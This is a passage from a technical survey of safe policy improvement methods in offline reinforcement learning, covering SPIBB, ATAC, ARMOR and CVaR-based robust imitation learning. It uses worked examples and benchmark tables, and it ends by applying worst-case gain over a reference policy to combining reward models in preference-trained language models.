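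*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the threshold with a budget. In each state, the policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) |π(a | s) − π_B(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s, a) is the error limit for the pair. The planner can move a lot of probability between well-known actions, or a little towards a poorly known one.

### When nobody has written the baseline down

Records of doctors or call-centre staff show what people did, but not the policy they followed. Simão and colleagues estimate that policy by setting the probability of each action in a state to the fraction of visits to that state in which people took the action. If a doctor chose a drug in 30 of 40 visits to a state, the estimated probability is 0.75.

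Their theorem keeps the original guarantee but adds

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) √( (3 |S| |A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

to the possible loss and 2δ′ to the probability of failure, where N is the number of recorded runs. No setting of the algorithm can reduce this term. If one could, a planner could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to do at least as well as that policy. The bound is again loose. With 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ′ = 0.05 and 2,000 runs, the extra term is about 16 in a problem whose returns lie between 0 and 1. The proof also has an informal step, which argues without a derivation that the estimated policy's visit frequencies are at least as close to the data as an independent sample would be.

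The table gives their results for the helicopter, with 1,000 datasets of each size. The true baseline averages 2.27, and the percentages are the share of trained policies that beat this figure.

| Method | Baseline used | Beat the baseline, 3,000 transitions | Mean | Beat the baseline, 10,000 transitions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | True | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| Threshold | Estimated by a network | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
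| Budget | True | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
| Budget | Estimated by a network | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Reward adjustment | None | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Double DQN | None | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

The estimated baseline was much worse than the true one, with a mean of 1.47 on the smaller datasets, so improving on the true baseline is a good result. But with 3,000 transitions, about a quarter of the policies trained by the better method performed worse than the true baseline, a failure rate that a hospital would find hard to accept.

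### An adversarial critic

SPIBB changes the 2016 objective to make it tractable. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the worst-case comparison and let a neural network play the adversary. Their method, ATAC, trains a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic) on a fixed set of records. For a policy π and critic f, let

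L(π, f) = average of f(s, π) − f(s, a)

over the recorded states s and actions a, where f(s, π) is the critic's value for the action that π would take. Let E(π, f) be the average squared amount by which f(s, a) differs from the reward plus the discounted value that f gives to following π afterwards. This is zero for the true value function of π. The critic minimises L + βE, which makes the new policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded actions while roughly fitting the data. The actor maximises L against that critic.

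The safety proof follows the same two steps as in 2016:

1. If π is the baseline, L averages to 0 for every critic, so the actor can always achieve at least 0.
2. The critic could choose the true value function of π, for which E is 0 and L is exactly (1 − γ) times the policy's true gain over the baseline. Its actual choice can only give a lower L. A policy with L of at least 0 therefore has a true gain of at least 0.

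The adversary now chooses a value function instead of a transition model, and β replaces the fixed error limits. The proof holds for any β, so a badly chosen β can reduce performance but not safety.

In the two-action example, suppose the baseline takes each action half the time and, according to the records, the sure action gives 4 and the uncertain one gives 8. The baseline is then worth 6, and the best possible gain over it is 2.

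| β | Critic's value, sure action | Critic's value, uncertain action | Actor's probability of the uncertain action | Gain according to the critic | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 7.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |

With β = 0, the critic does not use the rewards, and the actor does best by imitating the baseline. As β grows, the critic has to fit the data more closely, and the actor can move further from the baseline.

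The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true value function of every policy and that the actor can represent the baseline. With N records, the possible loss includes a term proportional to β/N, so β can't be too large relative to the amount of data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the data must also follow the baseline's own visit frequencies. The deep version only approximates the game. It updates the critic with a learning rate 1,000 times the actor's so that the critic stays close to its best reply.

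Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a 2020 collection of recorded data from simulated robots. They also ran a version with "absolute pessimism", in which the critic minimises the new policy's value, as in maximin, instead of its gain. The table gives some of the scores, with each dataset named by the robot or task and then the source of the data.

| Dataset | Policy that produced the data | ATAC | Absolute version | Best other method |
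|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 97.9 |
| hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 112.2 |
| halfcheetah, random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 38.8 |
| pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 71.5 |

The second and third rows are the best evidence for comparing with a baseline. The two versions share almost all of their code, but only the absolute one did worse than the policy that had produced its data. In the last row, ATAC failed to improve on the original behaviour at any β, whether the data came from human operators or from networks trained to copy them. No other method tested improved on it either. At least one condition of the theorem must not have held there.

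These scores date from 2022, so they are weak evidence of how ATAC compares with current methods. Cheng and colleagues also chose β for each dataset by trying policies in the simulator, which a hospital with only its records couldn't do. They argue that this tuning is acceptable when every policy tried is at least as good as the baseline, but their argument depends on the guarantee that failed on the human data.

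### The 2016 objective with learned models

A successor, *ARMOR* (2022), brings back the transition model. It solves

max over π, min over M in 𝓜_α, of J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref),

where J_M(π) is the value of π under model M, and 𝓜_α contains the models that fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. This is the 2016 objective with a different set of models. Each model also has its own reward function, so the method covers uncertain rewards as well as uncertain transitions.

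The reference policy π_ref can differ from the policy that produced the data. A company could compare a new policy with one that its engineers wrote by hand, even if the data come from an older system. The 2016 proof still applies, because the reference policy has a gain of 0 in every model.

*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training as alternating between making the model worse for the new policy relative to the reference and improving the policy against that model. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later paper on the same method, reports that the method improved on its reference policies in a wide range of settings and was competitive with several leading methods of the time. It also states that the safety property fails if the adversary is far from finding the worst model. Gradient training avoids the computation needed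 for an exact search but can't confirm that the adversary has found this model.

### Tail risk over sampled rewards

Petrik returned to uncertain rewards with Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. The planner has demonstrations from an expert and draws reward functions R from a probability distribution that fits them. For each R, it calculates the new policy's gain over the expert, ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_E, R), and it then solves

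max over π, of λ · E[gain] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[gain].

CVaR_α, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst 1 − α share of the reward functions. (The paper calls the gain "baseline regret", so the term there has the opposite sign.)

Suppose the expert takes the sure action worth 4, and r is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Switching to the uncertain action gains 1.5 on average. With α = 0.8, the tail consists of r = 1 and r = 2, where the average gain is −2.5. The planner switches if 1.5λ exceeds 2.5(1 − λ), which happens when λ is above 0.625. Under the 2016 objective, the planner would never switch, because r might be 1.

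With λ = 0 and only the worst reward function in the tail, the planner maximises the worst-case gain over the sample. Any other setting can allow a loss under some reward functions in return for gains under others, and the paper says that the method does not guarantee safety. The method is much easier to compute, however, because the transitions are known and the reward functions form a finite list, which makes the problem a linear program. The paper reports solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

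One experiment used a grid of white and red cells. In the single demonstration, the expert left through white cells, which suggested that red cells were worse but not by how much. With λ = 0 and α = 0.95, a planner that maximised the gain avoided all red cells. A planner that maximised the policy's own value instead took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a shorter route crosses fewer of them. The expert had crossed white cells too, so much of this uncertainty cancels out of the gain.

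In the neural-network version by Javed and colleagues, each training step finds which sampled reward functions are in the tail and gives each rᵢ a weight of

Pr(rᵢ) × (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)) if rᵢ is in the tail, and Pr(rᵢ) × λ otherwise.

With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, a reward function in the tail counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside it. Using the gain instead of the policy's value hardly changes the calculation. The expert's value under rᵢ doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it affects only which reward functions fall in the tail.

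Javed and colleagues derive this version in an appendix, but the objective in their main text uses the policy's own value. In one test, a robot had to learn to collect rubbish and stay off a grey border from three comparisons between demonstrations. With their method, it collected 8.4 pieces on average, while the best of five other methods collected 3.4. A method that used only the most likely reward function had learned a small reward for being on the white floor, and its robot mostly stayed there. In the Atari game Boxing, the new method scored 23.9 and no other method scored above 1.7, although the reward depended on three simple features rather than the screen image.

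For these comparisons, Javed and colleagues reported the λ that worked best. Training could become unstable when λ was close to 0, where the objective is most cautious. In a navigation test, the policy trained with λ = 0 had worse average return and worse tail risk than the one trained with λ = 0.2.

### Language models trained on preferences

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on human preferences. They fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from a reference policy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine several reward models: use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Its own proposal is to predict a distribution of rewards and derive a single adjusted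 reward from it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also lists methods that use lower confidence bounds.

Taking the lowest score is a form of maximin, and it can give a different result from the 2016 objective, as in this invented example with two reward models.

| Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Lowest score | Lowest gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
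| Reference | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

Ranking by lowest score puts Y above X, although Y is worse than the reference response under the first reward model and X is better than the reference under both.

The lowest score also depends on something that preferences can't determine. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes, the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to every score from the second reward model therefore changes no predicted preference, but it makes X's lowest score 6 and leaves Y's at 3, so the choice switches to X. The gains over the reference don't change. (The same paper proves a bound on regret, but it means the cumulative regret of online learning.)

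The penalty for leaving the reference policy also gives some protection. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that rewarding a policy for randomness, a related kind of regularisation, amounts to optimising for the worst case over a particular set of reward functions. But the penalty still allows small moves away from the reference policy, and these can make responses worse under one of the reward models.

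Calculating the gain would take little compute, since every reward model can score the reference policy's responses. The guarantee would cover only the reward models in the set. If they all overrate long answers, a longer answer will show a gain under every one.
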